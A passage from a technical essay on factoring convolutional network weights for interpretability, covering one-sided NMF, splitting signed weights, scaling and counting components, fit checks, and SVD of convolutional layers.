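With one component, one-sided NMF captures exactly half the squared weight. To see why, take a channel factor $a=(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$ of length one. The best spatial factor to go with it is $Va$, and the component then captures

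$$\|Va\|^2=2\,(2a_1+a_2-2a_3-a_4)^2$$

units out of 20. When all the $a_c$ are non-negative, the texture channels and the smooth channels pull this sum in opposite directions, so the best choice leaves one pair out. A multiple of (2, 1, 0, 0) captures 10 units, and so does a multiple of (0, 0, 2, 1). A one-component fit has no reason to prefer either.

Two components reproduce the table exactly:

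$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix}(2,1,0,0)+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}(0,0,2,1)$$

The first component is texture, which excites the neuron on the left and inhibits it on the right. The second is smoothness, with the opposite spatial factor.

The example is typical in needing just one extra component. Gillis and Kumar prove that $K+1$ one-sided components can always fit a table at least as well as the best $K$ unrestricted ones. An exact fit needs no extra component if the spatial maps of all channels with non-zero weights lie strictly on the same side of some plane through zero (or the equivalent in more dimensions). In the example, stripes and plain have exactly opposite maps, so they can't both lie on the same side of such a plane. Gillis and Kumar expect the extra component to be necessary in general when a table has many more columns than its rank. A weight table with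 hundreds of channels is often close to this case when a few components approximate it well.

Ding and colleagues give a small example of the other kind. On a table with five rows, seven columns and mixed signs, two SVD components leave an error of 0.27940 and two semi-NMF components leave 0.27944. They conclude that semi-NMF was easier to interpret without being less accurate. Subtracting the first of the two SVD vectors for the columns from the second gives a vector with only positive entries. According to Gillis and Kumar's theory, this is enough to guarantee that the best semi-NMF fits the table exactly as well as SVD. The errors probably differ slightly because the algorithm stopped a little early.

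Counting one-sided components can therefore exaggerate how much structure the weights contain, because two components with opposite spatial factors may amount to a single contrast between two groups of channels. This is relevant to the HF-factor and LF-factor, whose spatial maps *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes as very close to symmetric.

### Many answers with the same fit

The two-component answer above is easy to read, but one-sided NMF gives no reason to choose it. Add any non-negative vector $n$ to both channel factors. Because the spatial factors are opposites, the additions cancel:

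$$s_1(a_1+n)^{\top}+s_2(a_2+n)^{\top}=s_1a_1^{\top}+s_2a_2^{\top}+(s_1+s_2)\,n^{\top}=V$$

Every pair of channel factors in the table fits the example exactly, with the spatial factors scaled to (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1).

| Origin | First channel factor | Second channel factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |
| Adding (0, 0, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 4, 2) |
| Adding (10, 10, 10, 10) | (12, 11, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 12, 11) |
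| Updates by Ding and colleagues | (2.27, 1.42, 0.27, 0.42) | (0.27, 0.42, 2.27, 1.42) |
| Updates by Gillis and Kumar | (2.3, 1.3, 0, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.3, 2, 1.8) |

In the second row, the first factor weights all four texture and smoothness channels equally. Smooth areas on the left inhibit the neuron, but a reader might conclude from this factor that they excite it, because the inhibition is hidden in the second factor, which is now twice as large as it should be. In the third row, the two factors are nearly identical, and their feature visualizations would presumably look much alike.

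The last two rows show that this is a practical problem. Both algorithms factor the same weights and start from the K-means groups with 0.2 added to every entry, as Ding and colleagues recommend. That gives the channel factors (1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 1.2). Under the multiplicative rule, each channel's two numbers keep a constant product in this example, 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so neither can reach zero. The error shrinks towards zero, but the factors still overlap by an amount that depends on the arbitrary 0.2. The updates by Gillis and Kumar reach a perfect fit after one round and then stop, leaving the blurred channel at 0.8 in what should be the texture factor.

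Exactly opposite spatial factors make the problem unusually bad, since $n$ can then be anything non-negative. But one-sided NMF always has some freedom when it has two or more components. For any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $Z$ without negative entries, replacing $H$ with $HZ$ and $S$ with $S(Z^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves the product unchanged, and $HZ$ is still non-negative. *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes the same kind of link between exact factorizations in ordinary NMF, but there both new matrices must stay non-negative, which can exclude most choices of $Z$. In one-sided NMF the spatial factors can have negative entries, so some of one channel factor can always be blended into another.

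A channel that appears in both factors of a one-sided fit is therefore not good evidence that the neuron uses that channel in two ways, even if its numbers in both are very large. Gillis and Kumar construct a table with two positions and three channels, whose maps are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Two one-sided components can approximate this table arbitrarily closely but never match it exactly. As the approximation improves, the third channel's numbers in both factors grow without limit, and its two huge contributions almost cancel. Gillis and Kumar consider such cases unlikely in practice, but less extreme cancellation can occur without a specially constructed table.

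*Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that practitioners often narrow the choice by adding constraints such as sparsity, which favours factors with many zeros, to find the most meaningful solution. In the example, sparsity would pick (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1). Convex-NMF, another variant from Ding and colleagues, builds each spatial factor as a non-negative mix of the maps of actual channels. It gave sharper groups in their five-by-seven table, but it wouldn't narrow the choice here. Adding $n$ doesn't change the spatial factors, so every row of the table above satisfies the convex-NMF constraint too.

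### Splitting positive and negative weights

There is another way to deal with signed weights, which uses ordinary NMF after all. Write the excitatory weights and the inhibitory weights as separate rows, with the minus signs removed from the latter:

| | stripes | dots | plain | blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, excites | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| centre, excites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, excites | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
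| left, inhibits | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| centre, inhibits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, inhibits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new table has no negative entries, and ordinary NMF with two components reproduces it exactly. This time the channel factors must be (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1), up to scale and order. The row (2, 1, 0, 0) must be a sum of non-negative multiples of the channel factors, which can't cancel, so any factor that contributes to it must be zero for plain and blurred. Likewise, any factor that contributes to (0, 0, 2, 1) must be zero for stripes and dots. A factor that contributed to both kinds of row would be zero everywhere, so each kind has one factor to itself, and that factor must be a multiple of the row.

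Every component now has two non-negative maps, one for excitation and one for inhibition. For the texture component these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 0, −1), the same signed spatial factor as before. In general, if $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ hold the two sets of maps, then

$$V=V^{+}-V^{-}\approx(P^{+}-P^{-})\,H^{\top}$$

so the result is a one-sided factorization with $S=P^{+}-P^{-}$. Its squared error is at most twice that of the split fit. The reverse doesn't hold. With the channel factors (2, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 4, 2), the signed fit is perfect, but the best non-negative approximation to the row (2, 1, 0, 0) is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which misses half of its squared weight.

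The split thus excludes explanations in which one component adds excitation that another cancels. This seems a sensible default for interpreting weights. If a channel has no connection to the neuron at some position, describing it as both exciting and inhibiting the neuron there is needlessly confusing.

Allowing cancellation sometimes gives a shorter description, though. Suppose three channels have the spatial maps (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). The third map is the sum of the first two, so two one-sided components fit all three channels, and the third channel belongs equally to both. At the centre, its inhibition from one component cancels its excitation from the other. Splitting puts that excitation and inhibition in separate rows, so the third channel's column is no longer the sum of the other two, and the split table needs three components.

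Splitting also doesn't make the factorization unique for every neuron. If all the weights are positive, it only adds rows of zeros. A neuron with two positions and two channels, and the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has at least two exact non-negative factorizations. One uses the channel factors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other uses (2, 1) and (1, 2). *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* gives a geometric example with exactly four solutions, and a slight change to it produces infinitely many. Gillis and colleagues name separability and sufficient scattering as two conditions that help make the factors identifiable. Separability roughly means that every component has at least one data point to itself. In the example, each component has both channels and rows to itself. Splitting helps real weights meet these conditions because every non-zero weight leaves a zero in the matching row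 of opposite sign, but it can't guarantee that the zeros fall where they are needed.

### What the 2021 articles did

The two Distill articles don't explicitly state whether their figures come from a signed fit or a split one. According to a footnote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the channel factor must be positive, but the spatial factor can have both positive and negative values. This is consistent with either method, because subtracting the two maps of a split component also gives a signed spatial factor.

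Another footnote in the same article ends with "We treat positive and negative influences separately." This seems to describe the split, but the rest of the footnote is about expanded weights, so it could refer to how the researchers calculate those. *Visualizing Weights* reuses the factorization and labels the weights "excitatory and inhibitory", which makes the split slightly more likely.

The available software also slightly favors the view that the weights were split by sign before factoring. Two code notebooks accompany *Visualizing Weights*, one by Chris Olah for Lucid, a TensorFlow library for visualizing networks, and one by Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim for Captum, a PyTorch library. Lucid has a helper called ChannelReducer for factoring large arrays. The documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, describes the helper as a wrapper around the decomposition methods in scikit-learn,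 a general machine-learning library, and mentions no special treatment of signs. The NMF in scikit-learn rejects any table with negative entries, so using this helper on signed weights requires separating the signs first. xbtorch, a library with an NMF module for compressing training gradients, also separates positive and negative values before factoring. The split is therefore the more likely reading of the 2021 results. If the researchers used a signed fit instead, the exact mix of neurons in each of their channel factors depends partly on the algorithm and its starting point.

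## Scaling, ordering and counting the components, and checking the fit

A sign rule limits how channels can group, but it leaves the size of each factor open. For any positive number $d$,

$$s_k\,a_k^{\top}=\Big(\tfrac1d\,s_k\Big)\big(d\,a_k\big)^{\top}$$

so doubling a channel factor and halving its spatial factor changes none of the weights. The review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls this freedom, along with the freedom to reorder the components, unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. That is fair for anyone who only uses the product of the factors. People who interpret weights look at the factors separately, and a channel number of 0.9 tells them little until they know how the scale was set.

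Neurons in a stacked family share their channel factors, so they also share $d$, and their spatial maps for a given component grow or shrink together. This makes it safe to compare how strongly two neurons use the same component, unless someone has rescaled each map separately for display.

### Conventions for the scale

Take a made-up neuron with two texture channels and four smooth ones. On the left of its kernel, the texture channels have weights 8 and 6, and the smooth channels have −6 each. The weights on the right are the same with opposite signs, and the centre is zero. Two components fit this exactly, and they look different under each convention:

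| Convention | Texture: channels; map | Smoothness: channels; map |
|---|---|---|
| Channel factor of length one | (0.8, 0.6); (10, 0, −10) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5); (−12, 0, 12) |
| Largest channel number is one | (1, 0.75); (8, 0, −8) | (1, 1, 1, 1); (−6, 0, 6) |
| Channel numbers sum to one | (0.57, 0.43); (14, 0, −14) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25); (−24, 0, 24) |
| Map runs from −1 to 1 | (8, 6); (1, 0, −1) | (6, 6, 6, 6); (−1, 0, 1) |

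If the channel factors have length one, the squared values in a map add up to the component's total squared weight, which is 200 for texture and 288 for smoothness. If the largest channel number is one, the map shows the weights of the strongest channel. If the channel numbers sum to one, they are proportions, and the map shows what happens when all the component's channels are active at level one. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that this last scaling loses no generality, because the other factor can be rescaled to compensate.

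All three conventions put the size of a component into its spatial map, so a reader can compare maps across components but can compare channel numbers only within a component. Scaling the maps to between −1 and 1 moves the size into the channel factors, provided each channel factor is multiplied by the number its map was divided by. Each channel number is then that channel's weight at the position where the map peaks. If someone rescales only the maps for a figure, neither the maps nor the channel factors show how large each component is.

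The choice of convention can also change which component is larger. Smoothness is larger by length (12 against 10) and by sum (24 against 14), but texture has the larger single weight (8 against 6). RcppML's *nmf fundamentals*, the guide to an NMF software package, moves the scale of both factors into a separate number for each component, which is meant to make the factors comparable and rank them by importance. In this example, that ranking would depend on how one measures the size of a factor.

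Unlike rescaling the factors, rescaling the weights before factoring them changes the fit. If every channel's map were rescaled to the same length, a channel with negligible weights would influence the components as much as one with large weights. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* warns that such normalization may amplify noise.

### Reading the published coefficients

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives coefficients for its two channel factors, the HF-factor (a mix of channels that respond to fine texture) and the LF-factor (a mix of channels that respond to smooth areas). For each factor, it lists five coefficients for the connections from conv2d2 and five for those from conv2d1, one layer further back.

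| Factor | Five listed coefficients | Sum of squares | Fifth ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF, conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 2.48 | 0.59 |
| LF, conv2d2 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| HF, conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 2.36 | 0.60 |
| LF, conv2d1 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

Three of the four sums of squares are above one, so these channel factors don't have unit length. The coefficients don't sum to one either, and no factor has a largest entry of one.

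The values 0.93 and 0.44 mean that the high-frequency channels matter about twice as much to these neurons only if the spatial maps have the same scale for both factors. A caption in the article reads "Weight magnitudes normalized between -1 and 1", but we can't tell from it whether the channel factors were rescaled to compensate or the normalization was only for display. We also can't tell whether each map was normalized separately. If each was, the article's remark that the two factors are "very close to symmetric" is about the shape of the maps and not their strength.

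The scale of each factor may come from the starting values and the algorithm rather than from a deliberate choice. The researchers may have used scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.NMF*, whose objective by default depends only on the product of the two factors and so doesn't fix the size of either. Optional penalty terms can change this. For example, a penalty on the squared length of both factors favours giving them equal lengths.

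Rescaling doesn't change the ratios within a factor, since $d$ cancels. In the LF-factor, the fifth coefficient is 77% of the first for conv2d2 and 86% for conv2d1, compared with 59% and 60% in the HF-factor. This suggests that the low-frequency mix is spread more evenly over its leading channels, but the conclusion is tentative because blending some of one channel factor into the other can also flatten a mix.

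### Order and colour

SVD returns its components from largest to smallest, and the first two are the same whether one keeps two or ten. One-sided NMF has no such order. A fit with three components may not contain the two from a two-component fit, so one can't assume that the top few components of a large fit are the best small set.

Sorting by size after the fact is possible, but the sizes don't add up. For two components,

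$$\|s_1a_1^{\top}+s_2a_2^{\top}\|^2=\|s_1\|^2\|a_1\|^2+\|s_2\|^2\|a_2\|^2+2\,(s_1\cdot s_2)(a_1\cdot a_2)$$

The last term is negative when the spatial maps are opposites and the channel factors overlap. In the four-channel example from the discussion of sign, the channel factors (12, 11, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 12, 11) fit a table whose squared weights total 20, but the squared weights of each component alone total 930. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes extracting "the strongest two factors" from three other networks but does not define strength.

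Fitting the components one at a time, as Denton and colleagues did for CP, would impose an order on them, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Kalle, Rudkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Tensor Decomposition for Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried it on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. With the number of weights reduced by a factor of 3.25, fitting the components one by one gave an accuracy of 5.1% on ImageNet, compared with 63.1% for fitting them together.

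Because the factors have no fixed order, their colours in a display can be inconsistent across neurons. *Visualizing Weights* shows ten neurons from mixed4d, each with three spatial factors drawn in red, green and blue. If each neuron has its own factorization, red may stand for different groups of channels in different neurons. Three colours can be assigned to three factors in six ways, so once the first neuron's colours are fixed, the other nine neurons can be coloured in $6^9$ ways, or about ten million. *Weight Banding* (2021), which uses the same display to study stripes in the last convolutional layer, calls the assignment arbitrary and uses a heuristic, which it doesn't describe, to keep the colours consistent across neurons.

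A simple rule is to choose a reference neuron and, for every other neuron, pick the one of the six colour assignments that makes its channel factors most similar to the reference's. Matching the spatial maps instead would be risky if the aim is to show that neurons share a spatial pattern, because the rule would favour assignments that make the maps look alike. Factoring the neurons as one stacked matrix avoids the need for matching, because they then share their channel factors.

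The number of components is also usually set to three to match the display's colour channels, rather than to fit the weights. If a neuron needs only two components, the factorization will split one of them or add noise to it, and if a neuron needs six, half its structure will be lost. The coloured picture looks equally tidy in both cases, so it can't be used to check the number of components.

### How many components to keep

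The most basic check is the share of squared weight that $K$ components explain:

$$Q_K=1-\frac{\|V-SH^{\top}\|^2}{\|V\|^2}$$

*Visualizing Weights* uses the term explained "variance", which normally involves subtracting an average first. Squared weight is simpler here because a weight of zero means no connection.

SVD gives useful bounds on this number. No fit with $K$ components can explain more than SVD does with $K$. Gillis and Kumar's result that one extra component always makes up for the sign constraint means that the best one-sided fit explains at least as much as SVD does with $K-1$. In the six-channel example, one SVD component explains everything, while one one-sided component explains 288 of 488 units, or 59%. A second one-sided component brings this to 100%. If a one-sided fit with $K$ components falls below SVD with $K-1$, the algorithm has stopped at a poor solution and needs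 a different start. (The lower bound doesn't apply to fits that split positive and negative weights first, because the split is a tighter constraint.)

The explained share should be compared with a baseline, because a few components explain part of even a random table. A single neuron's 9 × 192 table has at most nine SVD components, so the largest two must explain at least 22% whatever the weights are. If the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, the largest two explain about 30% on average. For a 54 × 192 table that stacks six neurons, the average is only about 8%. An explained share of 40% would therefore be unremarkable for one neuron but quite striking for a family of six.

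Real weights need a more careful baseline than random draws. Shuffling every entry of the table also removes the differences in size between channels, and those alone can make a table easier to compress. A better test shuffles the positions within each channel's map separately, which keeps each channel's set of weights and removes only the spatial agreement between channels. Comparison with an untrained copy of the network shows whether the structure comes from training or from the architecture. This matters for neurons behind a bottleneck, because their expanded weights have limited rank even before training. A third baseline is a set of neurons picked at random from the same layer. The high-low frequency detectors were grouped because they looked alike, so one would expect them to share components more than most sets do.

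Researchers who compress networks sometimes automate the choice of $K$. Kalle and colleagues use variational Bayesian matrix factorization, which estimates how many components stand out from noise in a matrix. It assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which they list as a limitation. They then adjust the number of components up or down using a ratio they set for each network. For six layers of ResNet-18, one such setting gave between 134 and 1,167 CP components per layer. Two or three components can describe a family of similar neurons, but judging by these counts, a whole layer seems much harder to summarize.

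### Stability

A good fit doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same components. To test this, one can repeat the factorization from many random starts, bring the factors to a common scale, match them across runs and measure how similar the matched factors are. The factors need to be compared as well as the error, because one-sided NMF solutions with identical fits can have very different channel factors.

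Fixing the starting point doesn't solve this. Kalle and colleagues start their Tucker fits from an SVD, which makes the results fully reproducible, but each result may still be one of many equally good fits. For CP, they used five random seeds on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). With the ordinary weight error as the objective, ImageNet accuracy varied by 0.45 percentage points (one standard deviation) around 65.85% at mild compression, and by 2 points around 37.43% at stronger compression. These figures don't show whether the different seeds produced the same components.

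For interpretation, it would also help to repeat the factorization with $K$ changed by one, and with each neuron of the family left out in turn. If the HF-factor disappeared when $K$ went from two to three, or when one of the six detectors was left out, it would be hard to call that factor part of the network.

### Weight error and output error

A factorization can explain most of the squared weight and still get the neuron's behaviour badly wrong. Write $e$ for the errors in a neuron's weights, flattened into one list, and $x$ for the patch of input that the weights multiply. Before the ReLU, the neuron's output is off by $e^{\top}x$. Averaged over many patches, the squared error is

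$$\big\langle (e^{\top}x)^2\big\rangle=e^{\top}\Sigma\,e,\qquad \Sigma=\langle xx^{\top}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average. The squared weight error is just $e^{\top}e$. The two agree for every possible $e$ only when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, meaning that every input has a mean square of one and the product of any two different inputs averages zero. Kalle and colleagues derive the same relation for whole convolutional layers, and credit Denton and colleagues with using such a measure in 2014.

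Hidden layers are far from this ideal because their inputs are never negative. Suppose a neuron has 1,728 weights, each off by 0.01, so the squared errors sum to 0.17 whatever their signs. If every input equals one, the output is off by 17.28 when all the errors are positive, but typically by only about 0.42 when their signs are random.

Channels also differ in how active they are. In a ReLU network with no normalization between the layers, doubling a channel's activations and halving all the weights applied to them does not change the network's output. This rescaling changes the weight error and can change which components fit best, but it does not change the output error of any given approximation.

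Kalle and colleagues measured how much this matters. They compressed all the convolutional layers except the first with a Tucker decomposition that leaves the kernel positions intact. They compared minimizing the weight error with minimizing the output error, using the same number of components and no retraining.

| Network | Reduction in weights | Accuracy, minimizing weight error | Accuracy, minimizing output error |
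|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1.24× | 60.2% | 66.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 1.51× | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.4× | 58.9% | 66.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.77× | 30.2% | 63.3% |

The version that better reproduces the weights is much worse at reproducing the network. Kalle and colleagues also tried multiplying each weight's error by an estimate of how sensitive the network's loss is to that weight. This did even worse, with 1.1% on GoogLeNet at the higher compression, likely because it treats each weight separately and ignores whether the errors add up or cancel.

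They also compressed a single early layer of ResNet-18 with increasing numbers of CP components. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while the weight error fell smoothly, with no visible change at that point. The output error followed the accuracy much more closely. People often choose $K$ by looking for a bend in the error curve, but this result suggests that for early layers the weight error may not bend where accuracy levels off. In the last layers, the two errors behaved more similarly. Kalle and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

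The direct test of an interpretation is to put the approximate weights back into the network and run it on images. For a small family of neurons, overall accuracy is a poor measure, because changing six neurons out of 256 may barely affect it. Comparing the neurons' activations before and after is more informative. If accuracy is used, setting the family's weights to zero gives a baseline by showing how much accuracy depends on the family. Such tests need few images. Kalle and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and got 52.21% on GoogLeNet at the higher compression, compared with 52.17% from 50,000.

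### What published studies have checked

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the researchers saw two clusters in the weights before factoring them, measured how each factor responds to synthetic patterns, and found similar factors in three other networks. This is good evidence that the HF-factor and LF-factor respond to high and low frequencies. The article does not establish how much of the detectors' behaviour the two factors account for. It does not report the share of squared weight they explain, repeated starts, a shuffled or untrained baseline, or a test in which the factors replace the original weights.

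*Visualizing Weights* and *Weight Banding* give no measure of fit for their components either, but *Weight Banding* tests its main claim by retraining networks. Rotating the training images by 90 degrees, for example, also rotated the stripes. A poor fit could hide other structure in those weights, but it would be unlikely to produce stripes that rotate with the images.

Praggastis and colleagues compare the spread of SVD component sizes with what random matrix theory predicts for trained layers. They also check whether a score based on those sizes tracks test accuracy. These checks support their choice of unfolding, but not an interpretation of any particular component.

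Compression researchers routinely replace weights and measure how much the network's performance drops, but their components only have to preserve performance. The closest equivalent in the early circuits work is a curve detector that Olah and colleagues rebuilt by setting its weights by hand, without factorization. This test is missing for the HF-factor and LF-factor, though it would be a small job involving one trained network, six neurons and a few thousand photographs.

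## Singular value decomposition of convolutional weights

SVD can serve as more than a benchmark for other factorizations, and Praggastis and colleagues try to interpret its components themselves. They factor the matrix of output channels by everything else, in which each row is one neuron's whole filter. SVD writes this matrix, $F$, as

$$F=\sum_k g_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},\qquad g_1\ge g_2\ge\dots\ge 0$$

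The input direction $v_k$, or right singular vector, is a pattern that a patch can contain. The gain $g_k$, or singular value, is the factor by which the layer amplifies that pattern. The output direction $u_k$, or left singular vector, has one number per neuron and gives the proportions in which the amplified pattern reaches the neurons. The first input direction, $v_1$, is the patch of length one that produces the largest output. Each later $v_k$ is the patch of length one that produces the largest output among those at right angles to all the earlier input directions. The output directions are also at right angles to one another. This description applies to the layer's output before the bias and the ReLU.

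Take a made-up layer with two neurons, whose patches contain only two numbers, the amount of texture on the left and on the right. The first neuron has weights 2 and 1, and the second has weights 1 and 2:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}(0.71,\;0.71)\;+\;1\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\-0.71\end{pmatrix}(0.71,\;-0.71)$$

The first component responds to texture anywhere in the patch and raises both neurons. The second component compares the left and right sides, so texture on the left raises the first neuron and lowers the second. If a patch has 1 unit of texture on the left and 3 on the right, its products with the two input directions are 2.8 and −1.4. Multiplying these by the gains gives 8.5 and −1.4, which Praggastis and colleagues call the patch's signals. Distributing the signals over the neurons gives outputs of 5 and 7, the same as the original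 weights give.

### Patches or whole images

$F$ acts on one patch at a time. Software often implements convolution this way, as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) notes.

The alternative is a matrix that acts on the whole input at once. For a one-dimensional image with five values and a kernel $(a,b,c)$, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c&0&0\\0&a&b&c&0\\0&0&a&b&c\end{pmatrix}$$

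Every row contains the same filter in a different place, so the matrix has constant diagonals and is called a Toeplitz matrix. A real layer has two dimensions and many channels, so it needs a nested Toeplitz matrix. In the image classifier VGG-16, the second convolutional layer has 64 neurons with 576 weights each, and it computes their outputs at 224 × 224 positions. $F$ is therefore a 64 × 576 matrix with 64 singular values, while the nested Toeplitz matrix has 64 × 224² rows and about 3.2 million singular values.

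Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found an efficient way to compute the singular values of the large matrix. They assume the image wraps around, so a window leaving the right edge continues on the left. Many layers don't do this, as *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) points out, but the assumption greatly simplifies the mathematics. Convolving a regular wave of stripes with any kernel gives a wave of the same frequency, possibly shifted and with a different strength. So for each frequency, a small matrix describes how waves in the input channels turn into waves in the output channels. The singular values of all these small matrices, taken together, are the singular values of the large one. With $m$ input channels, $m$ output channels and an $n\times n$ image, there are $n^2$ frequencies and so $mn^2$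 singular values.

An input direction of the large matrix is a wave that covers the whole image, with a particular mix of channels, while an input direction of $F$ is a local pattern the size of the kernel. The gains also differ. The one-dimensional averaging kernel (1, 1, 1) has a gain of √3, or about 1.73, on a single patch, but a gain of 3 on a constant image that wraps around, because each value contributes to three overlapping patches. With a 3×3 kernel, each value appears in up to nine patches, and the largest gain of the large matrix can be three times that of $F$.

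Which matrix is better depends on the purpose. Sedghi and colleagues wanted to keep signals from exploding or vanishing as they pass through many layers, which depends on what happens to a whole image. Limiting the gains of the large matrix during training lowered a network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 6.2% to 5.3%. Limiting the gains of the reshaped weight matrix gave the same best accuracy, so the choice of matrix made little difference to accuracy even for this purpose.

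Praggastis and colleagues want to know what the layer responds to, and they argue that the large Toeplitz matrix obscures this. They consider the table of dot products between every pair of rows, which measures how similar the rows are. For $F$, the rows are the neurons' filters. For the Toeplitz matrix, the table contains a copy of the one for $F$ at each image position, plus comparisons between filters at different positions, whose meaning they find unclear. The comparisons across positions matter for image-wide patterns, because neighbouring patches overlap. But $F$ is the sensible choice for finding local features, since a wave across the whole image is rarely a useful description of what a neuron detects.

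### Heavy tails and test accuracy

The empirical argument for $F$ comes from random matrix theory. Martin and Mahoney found that the squared singular values of a well-trained layer's weight matrix tend to have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few values far larger than the rest. They describe the tail with a power law, in which the density near $\lambda$ falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail and, in their theory, a layer that has learned more of the correlations in its data.

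In the first layer of VGG-16, Praggastis and colleagues found such a tail for $F$ but not for the Toeplitz matrix. This is thin evidence, because a neuron in that layer has only 27 weights, so $F$ has at most 27 non-zero singular values. For the other twelve layers they give these figures:

| Layer | Singular values of $F$ | Singular values of Toeplitz matrix (millions) | $\alpha$ for $F$ | $\alpha$ for Toeplitz matrix |
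|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 3.21 | 1.66 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 128 | 3.21 | 1.80 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 128 | 6.42 | 1.87 | 4.48 |
| 5 | 256 | 1.61 | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| 6 | 256 | 3.21 | 2.07 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 256 | 3.21 | 4.42 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 512 | 3.21 | 5.58 | 3.27 |
| 9 | 512 | 6.42 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.61 | 3.03 | 2.28 |
| 11 | 512 | 1.61 | 4.81 | 2.58 |
| 12 | 512 | 1.61 | 4.09 | 2.48 |
| 13 | 512 | 1.61 | 4.02 | 1.75 |

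$F$ has the lower exponent in layers 2 to 6, but the Toeplitz matrix has it in layers 7 to 13. If a heavier tail meant a better matrix, the Toeplitz matrix would be better in most of the network. The exponents for $F$ are also rough estimates, especially in the early layers, where each fit uses at most a few hundred values.

The stronger evidence is about accuracy. Martin and Mahoney combine the layers' exponents into one score for a network,

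$$\hat\alpha=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,\log\lambda_\ell^{\max}$$

where $\lambda_\ell^{\max}$ is the largest squared singular value in layer $\ell$. A lower score should go with better test accuracy. Praggastis and colleagues computed the score for ImageNet models from three families, ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet, for which earlier versions of the score had given mixed results. They compared three ways of turning the weights into matrices, which were $F$, the Toeplitz matrix and the separate kernel slices that the earlier versions used. $F$ predicted accuracy best, and considerably better than the Toeplitz matrix. They present this as lines fitted to plots, without giving correlation coefficients in the text.

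The score uses only the gains, so it can't show whether the singular vectors mean anything. Replacing the input and output directions with random, mutually orthogonal ones would leave the score unchanged, but the network would no longer work.

Later work gives better support for the input directions. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, studied $F^{\top}F$, which depends on the input directions and gains but not on the output directions. They compared it with a second matrix that shows which changes to a patch most affect the network's output. They built this matrix by calculating the gradient of the output with respect to each patch, taking the outer product of each gradient with itself, and summing the results. Across pretrained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, the correlation between the two matrices was above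 0.9 in most cases.

Some agreement is inevitable because the gradient reaches the patch through $F$, and a change that $F$ maps to zero can't affect the output. But the correlations were lower before training, so the architecture can't explain all of the agreement. The agreement suggests that patterns with large gains also tend to matter to the later layers. The correlation is between whole matrices, though, and a few dominant components could produce most of it, so it doesn't establish that any particular singular vector is a feature.

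### Linking singular vectors to classes

Praggastis and colleagues propose a way to find out what the input directions of a trained layer respond to. For each image, they average the signals of all patches along $v_k$. They set a threshold for the layer at a high quantile of the signals from a representative sample of images. A vector is "significant" for an image if the image's average signal along it exceeds the threshold, and significant for a class if this holds for a large enough share of the class's images, usually 75%.

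The results form a hypergraph, a graph in which an edge can join any number of nodes. Each node is a singular vector, and each edge is a class, joining all the vectors significant for it. Vectors that belong to exactly the same classes form a group. If one group's classes include all of another's plus others, the first group counts as more general. This gives a hierarchy, with widely shared features at the top and features specific to a few classes at the bottom.

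The researchers study what a vector or group responds to by optimizing an image to increase the total signal for that vector or group, much as in feature visualization for neurons. They also look at the dataset images with the strongest signals, and at maps of where the signal is high in those images.

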